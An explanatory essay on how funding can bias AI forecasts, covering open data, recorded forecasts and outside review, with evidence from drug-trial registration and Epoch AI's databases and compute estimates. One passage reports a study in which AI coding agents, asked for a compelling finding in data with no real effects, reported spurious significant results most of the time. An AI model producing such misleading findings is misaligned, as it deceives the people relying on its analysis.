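# Open data, recorded forecasts and outside review as guards against funder bias in AI forecasting

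## How funding can bias a forecast, and the three guards

AI forecasting means estimating, with dates or probabilities, how fast artificial intelligence will improve and what will follow. Forecasters might estimate when a system will be able to do a given job, how much computing power the largest models will use in 2030, or how likely a serious accident is. Governments, companies and investors plan around these estimates, and many of them also pay for the work. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, lists philanthropies, AI developers, government bodies and investment firms among its donors and clients on its disclosure page, *Funders*.

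Most of these payers have a stake in the answer. A company that is raising money benefits from a forecast that powerful AI is close. When the same company faces a regulator, it benefits from an estimate that its models are harmless. A philanthropist who gives money out of fear of an AI catastrophe may find short timelines easier to believe than long ones. *Funder bias* is a systematic tilt in research conclusions towards what the payer wants or believes, whether or not it is intended. A single wrong forecast is not evidence of this bias, because honest forecasters are often wrong too.

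*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review covering 75 papers, found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as studies with other sponsors. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, so looking for sloppy methods would not have revealed it. Some of the gap may not be due to bias, since companies have little reason to run expensive trials of products they expect to fail. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for AI forecasts.

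People who worry about funder bias usually recommend some mix of three practices. *Open data* means publishing datasets and code so that others can recompute a result. A *recorded forecast* is a dated prediction, with a probability or number and rules for judging it, that the forecaster publicly commits to before anyone knows the outcome. A similar practice in experimental science is *preregistration*, which means publishing a study's question, method and planned analysis before seeing the results. *Outside review* is criticism by people who did not do the work and are not under its authors' control. It is adversarial when the reviewers have been asked to find faults or have their own reasons to.

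### Where a tilt can enter

Funding can bias forecasting from the start, through the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. Each of these projects could have been sound. An AI developer could likewise pay for careful forecasts of when models will pass medical exams but fund no forecasts of when patients will get fewer wrong diagnoses.

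Funding can also bias the choice of assumptions and data. A forecaster has to decide which past trend to extend, how far back to start it and which test scores to use as measures of ability, and the evidence rarely settles these choices. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A sponsor who wanted a result at one end of that range could have got it by choosing the right team.

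Software now makes this kind of search very easy. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI coding agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for a compelling finding, without saying which answer to prefer. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not help because their choice of tests depended on what they had seen in the data. Fixing the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem, but Gunsilius and colleagues point out that it would also remove the flexibility that makes the agents useful.

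A payer can also choose which finished result to publish, as election campaigns routinely do with private polls. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, written during the 2024 US presidential race, reports that the polls presidential campaigns release lean about 3 points towards their own candidate, although campaigns rarely make the numbers up. Selection doesn't explain all of that lean. A reporter who obtained Mitt Romney's internal polls after the 2012 election found that they leaned towards him by almost 5 points, so the campaign had also misled itself.

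Funding can also bias how a forecast is worded. Lundh and colleagues found less agreement between results and stated conclusions in industry-sponsored studies than in others, though that comparison rests on six papers. Forecasters have a lot of freedom in how they describe their results. For example, a forecast with a median of 2036 and an 80% range from 2029 to 2060 can be accurately described as "could arrive by 2029" or "may take until 2060".

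The hardest bias to see comes from hiring. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the late 1970s judged a drug by whether it suppressed them, which takes days or weeks to measure. A more cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years. Drug companies biased the field without corrupting anyone, by funding researchers who already favoured the quick measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. The leading industry-funded researchers had held the same views before they were funded, and several of them helped run the trial.

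None of these routes requires a lie, and the guards do not cover them equally.

| Where the tilt enters | Open data | Recorded forecast | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | No: the files cover only the question someone chose | No: the score covers only that question | Yes, if reviewers may ask what is missing |
| Assumptions and data | Yes: others can rerun the work with different ones | Partly: only after outcomes arrive, and over many questions | Yes, given the code |
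| Which result gets published | No, unless the files include the unpublished results | Only if someone registered every forecast beforehand | Only if reviewers learn that other results exist |
| Wording | Partly: readers can compare headline and numbers | Partly: the number is fixed, the prose around it is not | Yes |
| Who gets hired | No | Partly: a shared mistake shows up in the end | Partly: reviewers may come from the same pool |

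The last cell warrants some pessimism. Holman and Bruner also simulated a research community in which a neutral public funder worked alongside industry. When the neutral funder backed the most productive researchers, it made the distortion worse, because many of them were productive thanks to industry money. Choosing reviewers for their prominence carries the same risk.

### Resolution and the Brier score

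A forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong only if someone can later judge whether it came true. That judgement is the *resolution*, and the document, dataset or body used to settle it is the *resolution source*. The forecast "An AI system will score at least 90% on this named exam before 1 January 2028, according to the exam board's published results" can be resolved and names its source, unlike "AI will transform accounting by 2030".

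Once questions resolve, evaluators can score forecasters, usually with the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, 20% to one that does not, and 90% to another that does not. The squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, which average about 0.31. The one confident miss makes this score worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have received for answering 50% every time.

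*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Simpler scores can reward dishonesty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose score is the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she scores 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) and 0.70 by declaring sun certain.

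The Brier score removes that temptation. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when q equals p. If the forecaster actually believes the probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

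This works only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. If the funder's goodwill is worth k points of score for each unit of probability added to the forecast, a forecaster who believes p does best by reporting p + k/2. With k at 0.2, a forecaster who believes 70% will say 80%, and the average penalty rises by just 0.01. By comparison, the score of an honest 70% forecast differs by 0.40 depending on whether the event happens. On questions like this one, it would take roughly 340 independent resolutions for the shaded forecaster's average score to fall two standard errors behind an honest rival's. Counting how often the "80%" events happen takes fewer resolutions, but still several dozen. A record of ten or fifteen resolved questions can therefore expose a forecaster who is far off, but is unlikely to expose one who shades forecasts slightly to please the funder.

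The bias in a forecast can also depend on how far ahead it looks, as studies of stock analysts show. Analysts' employers may earn fees from the companies the analysts cover, or from the trading that optimistic forecasts encourage. *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) examined more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings and 38,000 of long-term growth. It found no link between the size of an employer's conflict of interest and the accuracy or bias of the quarterly forecasts, but analysts were more optimistic about long-term growth the more their employer depended on trading commissions. *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011) found a similar split among analysts whose own bank lends to the company. They forecast earnings better than their rivals once the loan began, but their growth forecasts were too optimistic.

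Both teams suggest that analysts protect their reputations when an error will soon show. This is a plausible inference from the pattern, and it applies uncomfortably well to AI forecasting. Predicting next year's benchmark scores is like forecasting quarterly earnings, while predicting when AI will match human experts at everything is like estimating growth, but with a vaguer definition and a longer wait for the result.

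### Five honest forecasts and one headline

Suppose a company that sells AI services hires five teams to forecast when an AI system will first be able to do all the work of a junior accountant, under a fixed definition. The teams work separately and honestly. Each gives a median, the year by which it thinks there is a 50% chance that this will have happened. The medians are 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2045, and their average is just past 2036. The company issues a press release about the 2028 forecast and never mentions the others.

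The three guards would not expose this selection, because it took place outside the 2028 team's work and nothing in the team's files can reveal it. The team has published its code, and anyone who runs it gets 2028. The team also recorded its forecast, with a date and resolution rules, years before any outcome. Reviewers may dispute some assumptions, but they will find the work competent. If the event happens in 2036, eight years too late for the result to matter, the forecast will look like an honest mistake.

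Chance alone is enough to give the company an early estimate. If five independent estimates are normally distributed around a common centre, the earliest falls on average 1.16 standard deviations before that centre, which is nearly eight years with the spread in this example. With twenty teams, the expected gap would be about twelve years.

A public entry for each of the five commissions, made before the company saw any of the forecasts, would expose the selection. Readers of the press release could then check how many forecasts the company had commissioned. An entry made later could miss the selection, even if it predated the outcome by ten years, because the sponsor might already have chosen which forecast to show. Medicine built its trial registries on this principle. Without a registry, an outside reviewer can still ask how many forecasts the company bought. 538, the polling analysis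 site, advised its readers to ask a similar question about any private poll, "Why am I seeing this poll in the first place?"

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled the effect of such selection in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. They simulated scientists testing whether a new treatment beats an old one, when in fact it does. A propagandist passes on to policy makers only the genuine results that happen, by chance, to favour the old treatment. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. A propagandist who paid for original studies did best by making them tiny, because small studies are more likely to favour the worse treatment by chance. Policy makers who heard directly from more of the scientists were harder to mislead.

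The simulated policy makers never discount what the propagandist sends them, but real audiences sometimes do. Agrawal and Chen report, citing a companion paper, that share prices move as if investors discount recommendations from conflicted analysts. Silver Bulletin similarly adjusts campaign polls for their usual lean, which it can estimate from many past races. Long-range AI forecasts have no such history from which to estimate a correction.

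### Could anyone check, and did they?

Any forecast whose funder has a stake in the result can be tested by asking whether a reader who distrusts the funder could check the claim, and whether anyone has. The second question is easy to forget, but published code that nobody has run protects readers only to the extent that the authors feared someone might run it.

The immigration experiment passes both tests. Besides the spread of results, Borjas and Breznau reported that teams who favoured immigration tended to find better effects from it, and teams who opposed it worse ones. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced those numbers but found that an oddity in how Borjas and Breznau had coded one variable had in effect dropped 80 data points, from four teams whose results ran against the claim. With the data points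 restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared under the outcome measure and weighting that Breznau had used in an earlier paper on the same data. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply, in which they argue that the critics' own checks lack robustness. The link to ideology remains in dispute, but a reader who trusts neither side can examine the coding decision, the outcome measure and the weights.

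## Trial registration in medicine

Drug research has had public trial registers for more than two decades, and enough trials for researchers to measure what the registers achieved. A clinical trial usually tracks many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and side effects. The *primary outcome* is the one its designers name as the main test of the treatment. If outsiders don't know which outcome was primary, a team whose drug failed to prevent deaths can present the trial as a success because the drug lowered blood pressure.

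A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers enter a trial's purpose, design and outcomes. From 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers registered all 25 later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier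 ones.

Twelve of the later trials also reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their teams had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in the success rate. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Hiding failures would have raised the rate. A shortage of good new drugs seemed unlikely, because nearly all the treatments had done well enough in earlier studies to win approval. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing trials. They acknowledge that they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

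Kaplan and Irvin list every trial with its start date and primary outcome, so readers can look for other explanations for the fall in the success rate. One is that the later trials measured different outcomes. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only 4 of the 25 later ones, the primary outcome was an intermediate sign such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to shift than illness or death. This explains only part of the fall, because among trials that counted illness or death the success rate still dropped from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. The start dates make it even harder to credit registration with the fall, because twelve of the later trials began before 1997, when the register did not yet exist in law, so their teams can only have registered them partway through.

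Broader samples suggest a much smaller effect. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, examined 1,122 trials published in one month of 2012. They found that 52% of registered trials and 61% of unregistered ones reported a positive finding. After adjustment for size, funding and design, registered trials were 13% less likely to report one, which Odutayo and colleagues considered little evidence of a difference. Most of the registered trials were registered late, so the comparison may understate the effect of early registration. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials registered on time with all the others. The others tended to show larger benefits, but the confidence interval just included no difference.

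Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a more direct sign of selection. In drug trials without preregistration, the number of results jumps just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if some teams adjusted or selected results until they crossed it. Registration probably reduces favourable findings, but by much less than the drop from 57% to 8% suggests.

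The heart trials also provide little evidence about funder bias, because their main funder was a public institute with no drug to sell. They test whether registration restrains researchers who would like a positive result. Companies gave money or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but trials before 2000 disclosed such support too inconsistently for a comparison. Odutayo and colleagues split their sample by funder. Registered trials without industry money were 25% less likely to report a positive finding than unregistered ones, while registration made no visible difference among industry-funded trials. However, the industry estimate was very imprecise and the contrast between the two groups did not hold up in further checks, so these results are weak evidence that registration fails to restrain sponsors.

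### The effect of a sponsor

In their review, Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results more often than other studies and were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on three things that reviewers of medical trials usually check: how patients were assigned to treatments, how many dropped out and whether the report omits outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, complained to Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for assessing such studies counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

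A gap between sponsored and other trials may still reflect differences in what they test. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by pooling studies that compare trials of similar treatments. Across 2,725 trials, they found no clear overall effect of commercial funding. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence a trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. The team, which also included Lundh, called for confirmation because the result differs from earlier findings. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reported a preliminary estimate of about 10% for commercial funding in general, from a larger project involving many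 of the same researchers.

Psychiatry offers the cleanest comparison because different sponsors have often tested the same two drugs against each other. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials paid for by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) extended this comparison to antidepressants and antipsychotics generally. A drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without that sponsorship.

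Most of the difference seems to arise after the trial is over. Sponsors were more likely to publish when their drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs whose makers had no part in the trial. Oostrom estimated that if the data included only one of every four trials run, adding the missing trials would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect. A more cautious assumption about how many are missing gives about 50%. Both figures are rough, since nobody knows what the missing trials found.

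The sponsorship effect also shrank after the journals' 2005 rule, and it was smaller among registered trials. This is the best evidence here that registration limits the influence of funders with a product to sell. It isn't conclusive, because a 2007 US law on reporting results and a general shift towards openness in the same period may have contributed.

### A fair test of the wrong rival

A sponsor can also get a favourable result from a trial that is well run, registered on time and fully reported, by testing its drug against a weak alternative. Suppose a new drug helps 50% of patients, the best existing drug helps 55%, an older one 40% and a placebo 30%. A large trial against either the older drug or the placebo will correctly show that the new drug is better. Doctors choosing between the new drug and the best existing one would learn almost nothing from that result, but the company could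 use it in advertising. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to choose weaker rivals for their products, which is one reason she compared only trials of the same drugs.

The choice of dose can also favour a sponsor's drug. A rival drug looks weak if patients receive too little of it, and hard to tolerate if they receive too much. People can argue over such design choices for years even when nobody has acted improperly. In 1996 a review without company sponsorship concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, relieved mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and reported that the herb did not work for major depression. The Pfizer team criticised the earlier research for using inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics of the Pfizer trial replied that its patients were so seriously depressed that even the herb's strongest supporters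 would not have expected it to help.

The choice of outcome can do the same, as it did with the heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Registration records these choices but doesn't improve them. Someone who knows the field has to read the entry and object if the comparison treatment is weak or the outcome measure is poor, preferably before the trial starts.

In Oostrom's data, doses, patient characteristics and other visible design features explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, with a wide margin of error. This does not rule out bias from the choice of rival drug, because her method holds the rival fixed.

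### Who checks the register

A register can help catch researchers who change their outcomes only if somebody compares the entry with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so in the paper. The team looked for outcomes fixed before the trial began, using the protocol (the detailed plan) if it was public and the register if not. It counted declared changes as correct reporting.

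Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. Many concerned secondary outcomes, but 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The papers also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring them as new. The team sent the journal a short correction letter for each of the 58.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
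| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* suggested that the people who run a register are responsible for errors in it.

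*Annals* published the letters but warned readers against relying on the project's assessments. Its editors considered protocols better evidence than registry entries of what researchers had planned, although none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One of the papers stated that its protocol was available on request. When the project team requested it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that the protocol was confidential, and the journal corrected the statement. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and no journal corrected the outcomes of any other.

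Goldacre and colleagues did not judge why researchers had switched outcomes or whether the switches changed a trial's message. The *Annals* editors maintained they had found nothing that would alter the interpretation of the trials they re-examined. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that, in the studies that checked, switching favoured significant results in about half of trials. This evidence shows that five of the most prestigious journals in medicine had let through undeclared changes, many of which anyone could have found in a public register, but it does not isolate the influence of sponsors.

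The project's own openness worked rather well. The team put every coding sheet online, where annoyed researchers and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and acknowledged two errors among 756 reported discrepancies. It still dropped its plan to continue beyond the six weeks, because the work was heavy and the journals had rejected most of the letters.

### Committing to publish before the results

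Psychology journals have tried a stricter arrangement called a *registered report*. Reviewers assess the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before the results are known, so an unwelcome result can't keep the study out of print. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

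That gap is large, but some of it may come from the kind of study people submit. Researchers who doubt a famous finding have good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication if the finding doesn't hold up. The comparison also concerns the preference of journals and authors for positive results, and doesn't measure the influence of funders.

Data sharing has progressed more slowly than the publication of trial plans. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 364 favoured the sponsor. The full protocol was available for 359 of the 409. Only 5 had data available to others, and the rest offered no access or some other route to it. Highly cited trials are more likely than most to report a success, so the 364 favourable results don't measure bias. The shortage of data matters more for checking, because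 outsiders who can read these trials' protocols can rarely recompute the results.

Compliance with registration is also incomplete. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 69% of 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021 had been registered in advance. Overall registration did not change significantly over those five years. Newer figures on null results come from too few trials to help much. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) shows null results in fertility trials rising from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, but the first period contains only five trials.

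Outsiders can also repeat a study from scratch. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington, with many colleagues, retested 274 positive claims from the social and behavioural sciences, using plans that reviewers had approved in advance. They found the same pattern of significant results for 55% of the claims. Nobody can repeat a forecast this way, because the events that resolve it happen only once.

### What carries over to forecasting

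AI forecasters could easily adopt the practice of naming a primary outcome. A group that forecasts twenty AI benchmarks can state beforehand which one it considers the main test of its method. If it doesn't, it can wait for the results and advertise whichever forecast did best, as might have happened with the twelve heart trials that succeeded on some secondary measure.

Forecasting could also use an equivalent of the registered report. Before seeing the result, a company or foundation could sign a contract to publish a forecast it commissioned. This would prevent much of the kind of selective publication that Oostrom found in drug research, without requiring a new institution. The funder would still have to disclose every such contract, because otherwise it could sign several and mention only one.

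Compulsory registration is much harder to reproduce in AI forecasting. Researchers register trials because laws require it and because leading journals can refuse their papers, but AI forecasters can bypass journals by publishing on their own websites. Drug trials are also difficult to conceal completely because they involve hospitals and patients, whereas a discarded forecast may be a single spreadsheet on one laptop. A voluntary register would tend to collect forecasts from people who were already willing to be checked.

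A trial's protocol also fixes what the researchers will measure and when, so whether patients have recovered is known by a planned date. Forecasters choose both the question and the date, so they can ask about an event that is almost certain to happen, or one that nobody can resolve until long after the funder has used the forecast. In medicine, there is some outside pressure on what a trial tests, though it is imperfect. For example, the US drug regulator recommends that makers of new antidepressants test them against the current standard treatment as well as a placebo. AI forecasters have no regulator to recommend harder questions.

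## Epoch AI's open databases

Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, lets anyone download its databases, whereas drug companies rarely give outsiders the data behind their trials. The main database covers more than 3,500 machine learning models since 1950. Epoch AI also publishes data on over 500 clusters of AI chips, over 170 types of chip, and the scores of leading models on more than 40 *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. It uses satellite images and permits to track the construction of AI data centres, and it estimates how many chips the largest companies own. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, change and republish the data as long as they credit Epoch AI.

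According to *AI Models*, the home page of Epoch AI's main database, an automated search looks for new releases each week, and staff add other models from conferences, older papers and readers' suggestions. Epoch tries to cover most models that set a record, received over 1,000 citations or reached a million monthly users, so the database isn't a random sample of AI research. Each entry has notes on how Epoch arrived at its numbers.

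Each entry also has a confidence label. Epoch intends the true value to fall within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and within a factor of about 30 of a "Speculative" one. These ranges extend in both directions, so the top of a Speculative range is about a thousand times the bottom. OpenAI's GPT-4 has the Speculative label because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about its chips and training time.

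Each entry gets one label, which describes the least certain of three values: model size, dataset size and training compute. A reader who deletes every Speculative entry may therefore lose some good compute figures.

### How Epoch estimates training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a developer publishes this number, Epoch copies it. For other models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods to estimate it.

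The first method counts the operations. A language model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

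Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. An outsider who thinks a quarter of the parameters are active when only an eighth are will get double the right answer.

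The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, the total is

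2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

OpenAI did not report the utilisation or the number format, so Epoch had to assume both. The V100 is roughly eight times slower on 32-bit numbers, which makes the format the more important assumption.

| Number format | Utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16-bit | 50% | 13.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
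| 32-bit | 30% | about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Epoch chose 16-bit because a large company trained the model in 2020, when that format was common. The choice is probably right, but if it is wrong, the estimate is about eight times too high. Epoch now uses a language model to help record number formats across the database, and found an error rate of 4% when it checked 192 entries. When Epoch has enough information, it prefers to count operations, which avoids guessing the utilisation.

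When a company reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to models with public scores and known compute, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the scores in question. This assumes that the company gets about as much ability from each operation as its rivals do. If it has found a better way to train models, the estimate will be too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

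### What an outsider can recompute

One of Epoch AI's most important estimates is that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. To reproduce this properly, a reader would download the models database, select the leading language models and fit a line to the logarithm of their training compute over time.

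Two models are enough for a rough check of how fast training compute has grown. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch lists among its key findings is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or about 4.2 times per year. The rate would be 3.4 if the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high and 5.2 if it is three times too low. A large error in one estimate changes the annual rate fairly little because it is spread over five years.

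A sceptic can also drop the doubtful entries and check whether the trend still holds. This test is useful but can introduce its own bias. If most of the doubtful entries are recent flagship models whose makers disclose little, dropping them removes the latest part of the trend, which matters most to a forecaster.

Errors that many recent entries share are more worrying. Suppose compute appears to have grown 5 times per year for five years, but every estimate at the end of the period is four times too high. The true growth rate would be 3.8 times per year, which is below Epoch's interval. If all the estimates had been four times too high from the start, the true growth rate would still be 5 times per year.

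Readers who disagree with a figure can email Epoch or publish their own corrected table under the licence. A dated copy of any download is useful, since both the entries and the definitions change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records, for example, that the confidence labels only became 90% intervals in June 2024.

### Recovering Chinchilla's data from a figure

Outsiders can sometimes check a result even when nobody has published the data. Epoch's researchers did this with the paper that introduced Chinchilla, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, analysed them in three ways, and concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. This advice influenced how other companies, including Google, trained their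 models.

The team's third method described a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, with the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or text, and the exponents α and β set how fast. Together they determine how to spend the next unit of compute.

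DeepMind had not published the results of the individual training runs, but its paper included a chart with a dot for each model. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted the dots from the PDF file. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 models, excluded five outliers and fitted the equation to the remaining 240.

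Their fit gave a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla and with the results of DeepMind's other two methods. DeepMind's published equation implied a ratio of about 70. With Chinchilla's compute budget, following that equation would have meant training a model of about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens.

DeepMind's confidence interval for one key quantity, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

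Part of the poor fit came from rounding. DeepMind had printed β as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source files gave 0.2849. The difference shifts one term of the equation by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The outsiders could not find the rest of the cause on their own. After they published, one of the lead DeepMind authors explained that the team had averaged the errors across models when it should have summed them. This made the fitting program stop before it found the best answer. It also made the confidence interval narrow, because the program barely moved from its starting point each time it ran.

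Others have since checked both sides' work. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes using software to read 115 points from a DeepMind chart. Those points gave a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's and close to the one Besiroglu and colleagues found. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original results under various changes and found that DeepMind's main advice still held.

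This is a good example of outside review working, but it isn't evidence of funder bias. DeepMind had nothing obvious to gain from an equation that contradicted its own model. The check also depended on luck, since a chart saved as an ordinary image would have been much harder to read precisely. Even the corrected equation leaves a lot of uncertainty about large models. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the best ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

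### Who pays for the data

Epoch AI's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on risks from AI. It gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch lists $47.8 million in gifts from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, about 96% of all donations with a listed amount.

Epoch also does paid work for the companies whose models it tracks. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind and xAI have hired Epoch for model evaluations. AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, bought consultations, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought research on trends in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Epoch lists no prices for this work and may omit projects worth less than $30,000, so readers can't work out how much of its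 income comes from AI companies and investors.

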